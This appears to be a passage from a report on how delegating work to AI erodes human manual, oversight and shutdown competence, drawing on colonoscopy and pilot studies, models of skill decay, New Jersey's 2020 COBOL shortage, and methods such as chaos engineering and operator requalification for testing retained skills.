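Airline pilots are a better comparison in that respect. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.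 Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The results mainly concern manual competence. The mental tasks also matter for oversight, since a pilot who cannot recognise a failed instrument cannot properly supervise an autopilot that relies on it. The study was small, and it tested the pilots only once, so it cannot show how well they would have done earlier in their careers. Hand skills may fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded in *Flying the Needles* (2016) that automation erodes pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

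### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. All the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

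In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often doctors in each study found a growth. The Polish figures are for adenomas, and the Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm.

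| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on other days in the same months) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Critics of the Polish study suggest other causes for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Allan Tucker, of Brunel University of London, said the endoscopy department was undergoing other major changes.

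The detection rate in examinations with AI supports these doubts. It was 25.3% (Healthcare in Europe, 2025), lower than the doctors had managed unaided a few months before. That difference could be chance, but an AI that helps should have raised the rate. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), similar AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Something other than fading skill, such as busier schedules or a different mix of patients, may therefore have lowered detection in Poland both with and without AI.

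Chance variation in individual doctors' detection rates is a weaker objection, because much of it averages out over the 19 doctors. One clinician told The Hospitalist that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. That is about right for one doctor, who would have performed about 34 of the 648 later examinations done without AI.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, though it does not rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had had more time to learn, which could hide a loss.

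The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This fits the Polish researchers' explanation that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If that explanation is right, the doctors kept their skill but paid less attention, and returning to unaided work might be enough to restore their performance.

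A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide some loss here too. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

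All of these results concern manual competence, because the doctors had to find growths without help. They also matter for oversight, because a doctor who cannot find a growth unaided will not notice when the AI misses it.

### Never learning the skill

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with describing skill decay, never-skilling and mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. A trainee caseworker would be mis-skilled if she saw hundreds of wrong refusals of self-employed claimants and took them for good decisions. That might be worse than knowing nothing, because she would confidently reject correct decisions.

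Never-skilling can be hard to see in the work itself. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year hospital doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

Some of the better evidence comes from a school study by Bastani and colleagues, who gave students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that these students later scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without AI. Students whose AI gave hints without answers showed no such deficit. Like the programmers learning a new library in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the students with unrestricted access mostly failed to gain a skill rather than losing one.

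Limited evidence from medicine points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. The kind of AI may also matter. A system that marks a growth on the screen shows the trainee what to look for, and the trainee still examines the bowel. An AI that reads the file, decides the claim and writes the letter leaves a trainee caseworker with little to practise.

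Staff turnover makes never-skilling more important over time. If a tenth of the agency's 40 overseers leave each year and the agency replaces them with people who have never decided a claim, only 14 of the original 40 will be left after ten years. The agency will then have lost much of its manual competence, and probably some of its oversight competence, even if those 14 have forgotten nothing.

### Relearning

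Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that relearning lists of meaningless syllables after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning them at first. Knowledge of real subjects lasts longer. Bahrick (1984) tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them 50 years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first few years, but much of what they still knew after that lasted for decades.

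Relearning is quicker partly because people often still have knowledge they cannot recall unprompted. A former caseworker who can't list the exceptions to the income rule may recognise them at once in the manual. She also remembers what a finished decision looks like, so she notices more of her own mistakes and can practise only what she has lost. If the law has changed, this helps less, and some of what she remembers may be wrong.

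Suppose a former caseworker needs one month of retraining (an invented figure) instead of four, and the agency can persuade 150 of them to return. Its cadre of 50 would grow to 200 in one month. If the agency then trained 300 newcomers as in the earlier plan, it would have 500 caseworkers after five months rather than eight, and a backlog of 420,000 claims rather than 720,000. A list of former staff with up-to-date phone numbers could therefore be valuable, though it would become less so as they retired or forgot more. There seems to be no good measurement of how long people take to relearn office work they had delegated to AI.

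### Shutdown competence

None of these studies tested whether people could still shut a system down safely, and researchers have hardly studied how that ability fades. It may be especially likely to fade because staff don't practise it in their normal work. A doctor who uses AI still examines patients every day, whereas an organisation might not need to stop its AI for years.

Shutdown knowledge also goes out of date, so the agency can lose some of its shutdown competence even if nobody forgets anything. For example, a technician may remember which program to stop first, but a colleague may have connected another program since the technician learned the order.

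### How much skill survives partial delegation?

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how people's skill changes when they delegate some of their work to AI and do the rest themselves. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks a person delegates. Δ is how strongly disuse erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it.

Practice raises skill in proportion to (1 − p)(1 − skill), because people learn only from the tasks they do themselves and have less to learn as they approach mastery. Disuse lowers it in proportion to Δ × p × skill. Skill settles where the two effects are equal:

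skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

| Share delegated | Skill if Δ = 2 | Skill if Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Huang and Vishnoi use Δ = 2 in their illustrations, but they did not estimate it from data. The other column shows how much the results depend on this value. The formula also does not show how many months skill takes to settle.

If p is fixed, the loss is reversible, because people who start with any skill at all end up at the same level. For example, if Δ is 2 and the agency cuts delegation from 80% to 20%, skill eventually rises from 0.11 to 0.67.

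The outcome changes in the full model, where people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. Someone who falls behind the AI then delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, while the reverse happens to someone who is ahead. The two stable outcomes are therefore full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

A line separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the line passes through the point where a person's skill is also 0.5 and they delegate a third of the work. Someone with that skill who delegates 30% learns slightly more than they forget, overtakes the AI and ends with full skill, while someone with the same skill who delegates 40% ends with none. A more skilled person can generally delegate more and still end with full skill.

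A better AI makes it easier to end up without skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even a person who matches it will lose their skill if they delegate more than about 11% of the work. The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegated 30% was safe with the weaker AI, but now ends up with no skill. They may not notice for a long time, because at first they get better results with the AI than they would alone.

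One remedy in the paper is to discourage delegation with a penalty. In the model, poor performance is (1 − skill)², which is 0.04 for an AI with a skill of 0.8 and 0.25 for one with a skill of 0.5. If an employer adds a penalty of 0.21 each time someone uses the better AI, people will delegate to it only as readily as to the weaker one. The person who started with a skill of 0.5 and delegated 30% would then keep their skill.

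The extreme outcomes partly reflect the model's simplifications. The model assumes that an unaided person always reaches perfect skill eventually, and in the main version nobody learns from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi also try a version in which people learn by studying the AI's answers. If that learning is half as strong as decay and the AI's skill is 0.8, people who delegate everything keep a skill of about 0.27 rather than 0.

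The fixed version may suit the benefits agency better, because its managers decide how much to delegate. But if they hand over more claims each time the remaining caseworkers fall behind the AI, they will create the same feedback themselves.

### Does skill collapse at a threshold?

Park and colleagues drew more alarming conclusions from a similar model. They claim that skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of human expert ability. They also claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve much of that skill, and that the loss is otherwise nearly irreversible.

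The threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill ended at 0.59 when the AI was set to 0.85, at 0.16 when it was set to 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was set to 0.95. The threshold is the point where average skill falls most steeply as the AI value rises. The underlying equations have no threshold at 0.85, because a state with full skill and no delegation remains stable in them until the AI reaches 1. Random variation in the simulation moves people out of that state at lower AI values.

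The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8. The model has two stable outcomes, and which one a person reaches depends on where they start, so the threshold's position probably depends partly on this starting value. Park and colleagues found that the threshold stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied five other settings, but they did not vary the starting skill in those tests. They call the threshold a hypothesis from the model.

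They estimated how fast skill fades in four fields, using one measurement in each. For colonoscopy, they calculated a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week from the Polish fall of 21% over 12 weeks. Almost any falling curve fits a single measurement, so, as they acknowledge, this does not test the model. At that rate, the Polish doctors would find adenomas in only about 10% of unaided examinations after a year. The full model would predict a slower fall because the doctors still practised on some days, but Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years.

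Two of the other estimates have further problems. The school estimate counts the 17% deficit as forgetting, although the students were still learning the material. The aviation estimate treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, which assumes nearly all of them would once have passed.

The strongest support for the paper's model is its fit to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The fit covers 102 results from 15 countries, uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and explains 94.6% of the variation. But the model took the level of delegation as an input instead of predicting it, so the fit does not test the feedback that is supposed to produce a collapse. Simpler curves with a separate baseline for each country fitted slightly better. The paper argues for its own model because it has only three parameters, but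 that count seems to leave out the starting score the model needs for each country.

Other causes could explain the falling scores. The average PISA mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, and 17 points of that drop came between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic's school closures. PISA tests different pupils each time, so a falling average does not show that individual pupils forgot mathematics.

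### What would 20% practice preserve?

In a simulation with an AI of 0.9, Park and colleagues tested rules that require people to do some of their tasks unaided:

| Tasks done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper correctly says that the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule. This is easy to misread as preserving 92% of people's skill, but their skill falls by more than half, from about 0.8 to 0.305. Only the 40% rule keeps it above 0.5, which the researchers treat as the threshold for resilience.

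The simulation supports a weaker conclusion, that regular practice helps and more of it helps more. It doesn't justify telling the agency to have its staff decide a fifth of claims by hand, because the right share depends on how fast caseworkers forget, which nobody has measured.

### Is the loss irreversible?

The claim of near-irreversible loss depends on what the model assumes about people with no skill left. Its equation for skill is

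change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where H is skill, D is the share delegated, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number ε lets people begin to learn when H is zero. Without it, they could never recover.

Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01 without measuring it. They describe it in their methods as a numerical device that keeps the equation from getting stuck at zero. They then say that recovering from zero to a skill of 0.5 without AI would take about 2,000 time units, and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

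But their own equation gives a much shorter time. With D at zero, the time to reach a skill of 0.5 is

t = ln((0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε) / (α(1 + ε))

With the paper's values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 92 units. The 2,000 figure matches 1 divided by αε, which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Another part of the paper gives 77.8 units, which is about what the equation yields if people start from 0.01 rather than 0.

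Skill also takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation, at the paper's baseline forgetting rate of 0.03. In this model, people regain a useful level of skill in roughly the time they took to lose most of it. Recovery takes only about 29 units when ε is 0.25, a value the paper associates with what individuals retain.

The equation also treats a former expert and a beginner with the same current skill alike, so it leaves out the former expert's advantage in relearning. Park and colleagues use the lower value of ε for institutions, which can lose their training programmes and records as well as individual skills. That is a real danger, but the model omits teachers. A shortage of teachers can delay recovery by years, as it would at the agency if only five retired caseworkers could teach.

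## What did the COBOL shortage of 2020 show?

On 4 April 2020, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey asked for volunteers who could program in COBOL, a computer language from 1959. The state ran its unemployment benefits on COBOL software, and many of the hundreds of thousands of people who had just lost their jobs could not get their money. COBOL skill does seem to have been scarce, but it was probably not the main reason they waited. This differs from the popular account, in which the programmers who understood the software had retired and payments failed because nobody could replace them.

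### Why states still used COBOL

COBOL is short for "common business-oriented language". Its designers wanted programs that could run on different manufacturers' computers and that managers could read. In *Built to Last*, the historian Hicks (2020) gives the example of a line that works out a social security payment: "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED". By 1970, COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world.

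Every American state once used COBOL to run unemployment insurance, which pays a weekly benefit to people who lose their jobs. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) counts 28 states that still used COBOL in 2020 and 22 that had moved to newer programming languages.

Replacing such a system was expensive. John Thomas Flynn, who ran California's IT department in the late 1990s, said it would cost $300 million to $400 million and that some officials preferred to leave the job to the next administration (Michigan Public, *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems*, 2020). The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reportedly spent five years and US$750 million moving its core software off COBOL (Increment, *It’s COBOL all the way down*). Federal auditors at the GAO reported in 2013 that some states lacked the money to modernise and others struggled to run an old system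 alongside a new one.

Keeping the old software also did little visible harm. Before the pandemic, a smaller share of claims took over 70 days to pay in Navarrete's COBOL states than in the other states.

### A surge in claims and a change in the law

New Jersey received about 7,900 new unemployment claims in the first week of March 2020 and 155,000 two weeks later, according to New Jersey 101.5. Weekly claims peaked at nearly 215,000 in the week of 4 April. Beach Radio's *Anger and incredulity at hearing on NJ’s unemployment system* reports that new claims had exceeded 50,000 in only eight weeks in more than 33 years, all of them in a row starting with the week of 21 March. Nationally, weekly claims reached about ten times the previous record of 695,000.

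In the same weeks Congress changed the benefit. The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, did three things that states had to build into their software:

- it added $600 a week to every payment until the end of July;
- it let people claim for up to 13 weeks longer;
- it opened benefits to self-employed, gig and contract workers.

The last change was probably the hardest to program. The existing rules required a claimant to have worked in a job that the insurance covered, and a self-employed plumber had no such job. Thomas Klinect, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Wired that states typically have months or years to rewrite software for changes like these. In April, NJBIZ's *NJ labor dept navigates expanded unemployment eligibility, demand* reported "speed bumps" in New Jersey with both the new groups of workers and the extra $600.

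Before any governor appealed for programmers, Congress had shaped the law around the states' old software. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that many policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages, but that changing the formula in the state systems would have greatly delayed the money. They chose a flat $600 instead, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work.

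Murphy made his appeal as an aside at his daily briefing. The state was already asking for retired nurses and doctors, and he said it should add a page for people with COBOL skills. According to Government Technology, he promised a later inquiry into "how did we get here where we literally needed COBOL programmers".

### What staff did by hand

Rev's *NJ Governor Phil Murphy COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 4* (2020) also quotes the state's labor commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, as saying that about half of new claims were going through without a problem, the same share as before the pandemic, and that those claimants began receiving money within two or three weeks. A claims examiner had to review the rest. Some people had left out information or already had an old account, and others were on temporary leave and didn't know how to answer a question about looking for work.

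If half of all claims still needed an examiner in the peak week, the examiners' weekly load had grown from about 4,000 claims to about 107,000. The department borrowed staff from other divisions, and staff worked overtime and weekends. One team worked through stuck claims in large batches, "hand fixing" them without phoning the claimant when possible. A year later, the New Jersey Department of Labor (2021) said it had tripled its unemployment staff, but the load had risen 27-fold at its peak.

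The state eventually resolved most claims. In September 2020 WOBM reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people were still waiting, some of them for months. The state had received 1.5 million claims since March, so between 2% and 3% were unresolved.

Navarrete gives fuller figures for Wisconsin, which also used COBOL. Its system rejected over 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to sort out each one. The unit that did this grew almost ninefold, from 16 people to 140, while the rejected claims grew at most fivefold, partly because the new federal programmes made each claim more complicated. In June, Wisconsin was still processing claims from March.

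### Were missing programmers to blame?

Hicks argues that the COBOL programs that processed claims kept running, while the website where people filed them failed. The website was written in Java, a much newer language. Hicks adds that states had laid off the people who should have maintained their systems, and that an unfashionable old language was easy to blame. When COBOL programmers offered to help, the states did not need them.

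The evidence about the website is weaker than the essay suggests. Hicks refers to "later investigations" but links to *Can't File for Unemployment?*, a Wired article in which Finley, So and colleagues (2020) inferred the cause from error messages in screenshots. New Jersey did not answer their specific questions about its technology, but the state's director of technology said that some parts of the system, which included mainframes (large central computers) and web servers, could not "quickly or readily scale upward". So old hardware may have slowed the system down even if the code running on it was sound.

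The timing is better evidence against the popular account. By 22 April, 18 days after Murphy's appeal, 3,000 people had applied to help, and officials told NPR that New Jersey was "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs". People were still waiting for money in September. If a lack of programmers had been the main cause, the delays should have ended much sooner, although the new recruits may have needed months to learn the system.

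The rules and the forms caused trouble too. Asaro-Angelo told state senators in September that the most modern systems in the country were having "the exact same problems", and that federal regulations would cause delays whatever computers the state bought, Munoz (2020) reported in *Labor commissioner*. He was under attack and had reason to blame Washington, but the state's own innovation office later found something similar in New Jersey. Many claimants wrongly answered the question of whether they were ready, willing and able to work, the office's head, Dave Cole, said in StateScoop's *New Jersey expands push for friendlier digital services*, and that mistake can delay a claim whatever programming language the system uses.

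Hicks probably goes too far in saying that states did not need COBOL programmers. Cole said in Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor’s collaboration with New Jersey to overhaul unemployment* (2024) that New Jersey had brought in more people with COBOL experience since the pandemic began. The argument about budgets is more persuasive. When Wired looked, the state's technology office was asking for volunteers but had no job openings for programmers of any kind.

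### What the delays cost

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated the cost of the old systems by comparing changes in card spending between COBOL states and other states, a method called difference-in-differences. If spending fell by 10% in COBOL states after the emergency began and by 7% elsewhere, the extra three percentage points would be the estimated effect of the old systems. This assumes that spending would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Navarrete adjusted for Covid cases and deaths, and for how each state had voted in 2016.

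From 13 March to the end of 2020, card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. By a rough calculation, this implies a loss to the economy of at least $40 billion. The share of claims that took over 70 days to pay rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states.

The comparison uses COBOL as a sign of an old system, which may also have had a clumsy website or slow hardware, so it can't show how much hiring more programmers would have helped. COBOL states also leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about Covid, so they may have spent less for that reason. Controlling for votes deals with this only if votes are a good measure of caution. The estimate has also changed. *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, an earlier draft from 2021, put the fall in spending at 4.4 percent.

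A rough check suggests that the measured delays are still too small to explain 2.8 points. If unemployment benefits generously made up a tenth of household income in 2020, holding back 2.1% of them would delay about 0.2% of income. Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for late benefits cut their spending by about half of the missing income, so the direct effect would be about 0.1%.

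Navarrete points out that the official figures leave out the time people spent trying to file, and that when a household spends less, other people earn less. Shorter delays would also add to the effect. But together these would have to multiply the effect by more than 20 to explain the spending gap. Old systems probably made the delays worse, and some of the spending gap probably has other causes.

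### Cheap for decades, then scarce within weeks

New Jersey still had manual competence in 2020, since its examiners knew how to decide a claim, but it had far too few examiners for the surge. Nobody tested its shutdown competence, because the software was still paying about half of new claimants without help and stopping it would have made things worse. The state looked for people who understood the software well enough to correct it, which is part of oversight competence.

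The COBOL shortage of 2020 showed that skill can reduce the need for manual work. In the first year of the pandemic, New Jersey automated a million transactions. If each would have taken an employee five minutes, this saved about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 43 people.

COBOL skill had been cheap because the systems rarely needed much attention. Each state could get by with a few programmers and save a salary when one left. Then many of the 28 states needed to change their software for the same law in the same few weeks. New Jersey, Connecticut and Kansas were all trying to recruit, and a workforce that could handle routine maintenance was too small for everyone's emergency at once. (The same can happen with any skill that every employer has stopped paying for.)

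Opinions differ on how scarce COBOL programmers were. NPR reported that more of them were retired than working in IT departments. Hicks replies that most members of a Facebook group for COBOL programmers were between 25 and 35, but the group is hardly a representative sample.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating COBOL as the skill that mattered. The language is fairly easy to learn, and IBM announced free courses that April. Learning one state's software takes much longer. Wisconsin's contained about 8.6 million lines in 2020, which programmers had added to and altered over 50 years. Reading it once at 1,000 lines an hour would take more than four working years. Nobody would read it all, but somebody has to know which few thousand lines set the length of a benefit and what else depends on them. A retired state employee might remember this, while an equally good COBOL programmer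 from a bank would have to find out.

Retired programmers were the closest thing to standby capacity. Bill Hinshaw, who was 78, ran a Texas business called COBOL Cowboys, with a list of 350 veterans willing to help in a crisis. Split equally, that was 12 people for each COBOL state. According to Navarrete, some programmers came out of retirement to work for state unemployment offices, but not enough did.

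Volunteers are harder to assess because there seems to be no public record of how many of the 3,000 applicants knew COBOL or what New Jersey asked them to do. Hasnain Attarwala, a 30-year-old student who had studied mainframe computers, contacted the state after seeing Murphy's briefing and collected the names of other students who wanted to help. On 9 April he was still waiting to hear whether the state needed him, IEEE Spectrum reported. Even a skilled volunteer would have taken up the time of the few employees who could explain the system, much as trainee caseworkers take up the time of experienced ones.

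### Replacement, and translation by AI

New Jersey strengthened its COBOL system and improved the parts that claimants see, rather than replacing its core system first. Asaro-Angelo estimated in 2020 that a full upgrade could cost $200 million over five years. By 2024 the state had a new application form that still passed claims to the mainframe, and it described replacing the mainframe as a long-term project, according to GovExec's *Inside the Department of Labor’s collaboration with New Jersey to overhaul unemployment* (2024). The federal Labor Department now encourages states to modernise in pieces. There seems to be no current public count of how many of the 28 have finished.

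Some companies now offer AI tools that they say can solve the problem of old systems by translating COBOL into newer languages. Thomas (2026), a senior executive at IBM, replied that translating code and modernising a platform are different things. IBM sells mainframes and would lose business if customers stopped using them, but the distinction seems right in New Jersey's case. After a translation, the state would still have had complicated federal rules, a confusing question and too few examiners.

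AI could still have been very useful in April 2020. A person would take a long time to find every place in 8.6 million lines of code that limits how long someone can claim benefits, but the task is well suited to a tool that can read the whole program. With such a tool, a state would need fewer people who can read COBOL, though it would still need people who know what the program is supposed to do.

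A state could test a translated program by running last year's claims through both versions and comparing the payments. This check requires almost no knowledge of COBOL. But if the two versions pay a seasonal worker different amounts, someone has to decide whether the translation is wrong or the old program has been wrong for 20 years. The state also can't use the comparison to check how a new law should be applied, because neither version has handled claims under it. Both problems require someone who understands unemployment insurance and knows why the state wrote its rules as it did.

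In one way COBOL is an easier case than the AI system at the benefits agency, because a stranger can read a COBOL program line by line. Hicks quotes a supervisor who told one programmer that she wrote COBOL "like a novel". An AI model has no such text. Someone who inherits one can read its instructions and records and test how it behaves, but will learn much less about why it makes the decisions it does. Recruiting outsiders in a hurry would therefore probably help the agency less than it helped New Jersey.

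A state that uses AI to read its old code may be tempted to let its last COBOL programmers go. If it then had to stop using the AI before replacing the code, it would face the 2020 shortage again, with fewer retired programmers to call on.

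## How can anyone tell whether a retained competence is real?

New Jersey discovered how few people understood its benefits software only when it needed them. An organisation can find such gaps earlier by testing, but a discussion around a table may not be enough, because a team that describes a shutdown convincingly may still fail to carry one out.

| Test | What happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
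|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through an imagined failure | The plan has gaps, or people disagree about who decides | Whether anyone can carry out the plan |
| Simulator check | An examiner watches people handle faults on a copy of the system | These people can handle these faults | Other people, and faults missing from the copy |
| Disaster-recovery test | Technicians restore a system from backups or switch to a second site | The machines come back in time | Whether staff can do the work meanwhile |
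| Announced live drill | Staff do real work without the system on a known date | The work is possible with preparation | Whether it is possible without preparation |
| Unannounced live drill | The same, without warning | The people on duty could cope that day | Busier days and longer failures |
| Chaos experiment | Engineers break part of a running system and compare it with an untouched part | Users barely notice this failure | Failures that nobody thought to cause |

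Disaster-recovery tests usually have two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest the service may be down, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, measured as a length of time. If the benefits agency copies its records every night, a failure just before the next copy loses a day's records, or about 3,300 new claims. Hourly copies would cut that to about 140.

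AI adds to the list of things to restore. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* mentions prompts, configurations and access keys, as well as outside components that a customer cannot restore itself. But the agency could meet both targets even if none of its employees could decide a claim.

### Breaking things on purpose

In chaos engineering, engineers cause failures in a running system to find out whether it keeps working. Netflix built an early tool for this, Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of the company's virtual machines at random. Netflix announced the tool's public release in July 2012, according to the references in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017).

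Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, set out the method that Netflix's engineers had developed by then. Their example is a hypothetical test of the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

1. **Define normal output.** Netflix counts how many streams customers start each second. The number rises and falls predictably over the day, and it shows directly whether people can watch something.
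2. **Predict.** If the bookmark service fails, films can start from the beginning, so the number of streams should barely change.
3. **Break something.** The engineers make every request to the bookmark service fail.
4. **Limit the damage.** They do this only to a small group of users, and stop early if other measurements look bad.
5. **Compare.** They check the number of streams against that of a similar group whose bookmarks still work.

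Engineers call the harm an experiment can do its "blast radius", a term explained in *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019). Netflix accepts some of this risk because no test copy reproduces everything about the real system. Others may be more cautious, since *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources on running experiments on live systems.

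Netflix also repeats its experiments. When Basiri and colleagues wrote, Chaos Monkey ran continuously on weekdays, and once a month the company simulated the failure of a whole Amazon computing region. Its engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, so test results soon went out of date. The agency would have the same reason to repeat a test after each update to its AI.

The method also works for people. The agency could pick 400 claims at random, have caseworkers decide half of them without AI, and compare how quickly each half is decided and how many of the decisions tribunals later overturn. At most 200 claimants would wait longer. The agency would learn how well its caseworkers decide claims without AI, but not whether they could handle 100,000 a month.

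Netflix's own experiments mainly test whether software keeps working when other software fails. Chaos Monkey runs only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly. Its results therefore don't show who would respond at night.

### Google's disaster exercises

Google tests people more directly. Its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006 to cause failures in business processes as well as in technology, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. One early scenario had zombies overrunning a data centre. In *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013), Google's Kripa Krishnan explains that the exercise becomes "more of a people problem" because zombies are after the people.

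*Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider's account of the programme, explains that Google bars key staff, experts and leaders from taking part in some tests. In a simulated earthquake near its Californian headquarters, a system for approving internal requests switched over to another site as intended. It was useless there because the only people who could approve anything important or name other approvers were at headquarters.

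Google had also written an emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

In a third test, data centre staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where it was. One employee offered to put a six-digit sum on a personal credit card. Similarly, an inspector who read the agency's shutdown procedure would learn very little about whether the night shift could find it.

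One of Google's rules would suit the agency well. A team that knows its service will fail a test can accept the failure without running the test, which avoids a pointless outage, but a team that expects to pass must still run it.

### What reactor operators, grid operators and pilots must prove

Some industries have tested people by law for decades.

| Who | Duty | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
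| US reactor operators | Practical operating test | Every year | A pass, with no figure in the rule |
| US reactor operators | Written examination | Once in each programme of up to 24 months | A pass, with no figure in the rule |
| US reactor operators | Working shifts | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | None |
| Regional grid coordinators | Drills in restoring power after a blackout | Two a year | None |
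| Grid control room staff | Restoration training | Every year | None |
| US airline captains | Proficiency check | Every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | Satisfactory completion |

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require reactor operators to practise events such as a loss of electrical power and the malfunction of an automatic control system over each two-year cycle, often on a simulator. An operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. The agency could copy that rule cheaply for former caseworkers.

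Plants write and mark most of these tests themselves, so the regulator inspects the tests. According to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), each operator should face at least two simulator scenarios and five practical tasks. Each scenario should contain at least five malfunctions, and at least 40% of the tasks should require the operator to depart from the usual path. Different groups take the test in different weeks, so each week's version should repeat less than half of the earlier material.

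NRC inspectors also record a performance deficiency if more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail on their first attempt. They check that whoever failed has retrained and passed another test.

The rules for power grids are looser. The standard in FERC's *System Restoration Coordination* requires the coordinators who oversee each region's grid to hold two restoration drills a year and to invite each relevant operator to one at least every two years. Coordinators must prove that the drills took place, but the standard doesn't require anyone to prove that power would have been restored.

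A companion standard, WECC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, covers the generators that can start without outside power. Operators must test each generator at least every three years and show that it can start in isolation. Field staff with unusual tasks in a restoration need only attend two hours of training every two years, and the standard does not require them to show that they can do those tasks.

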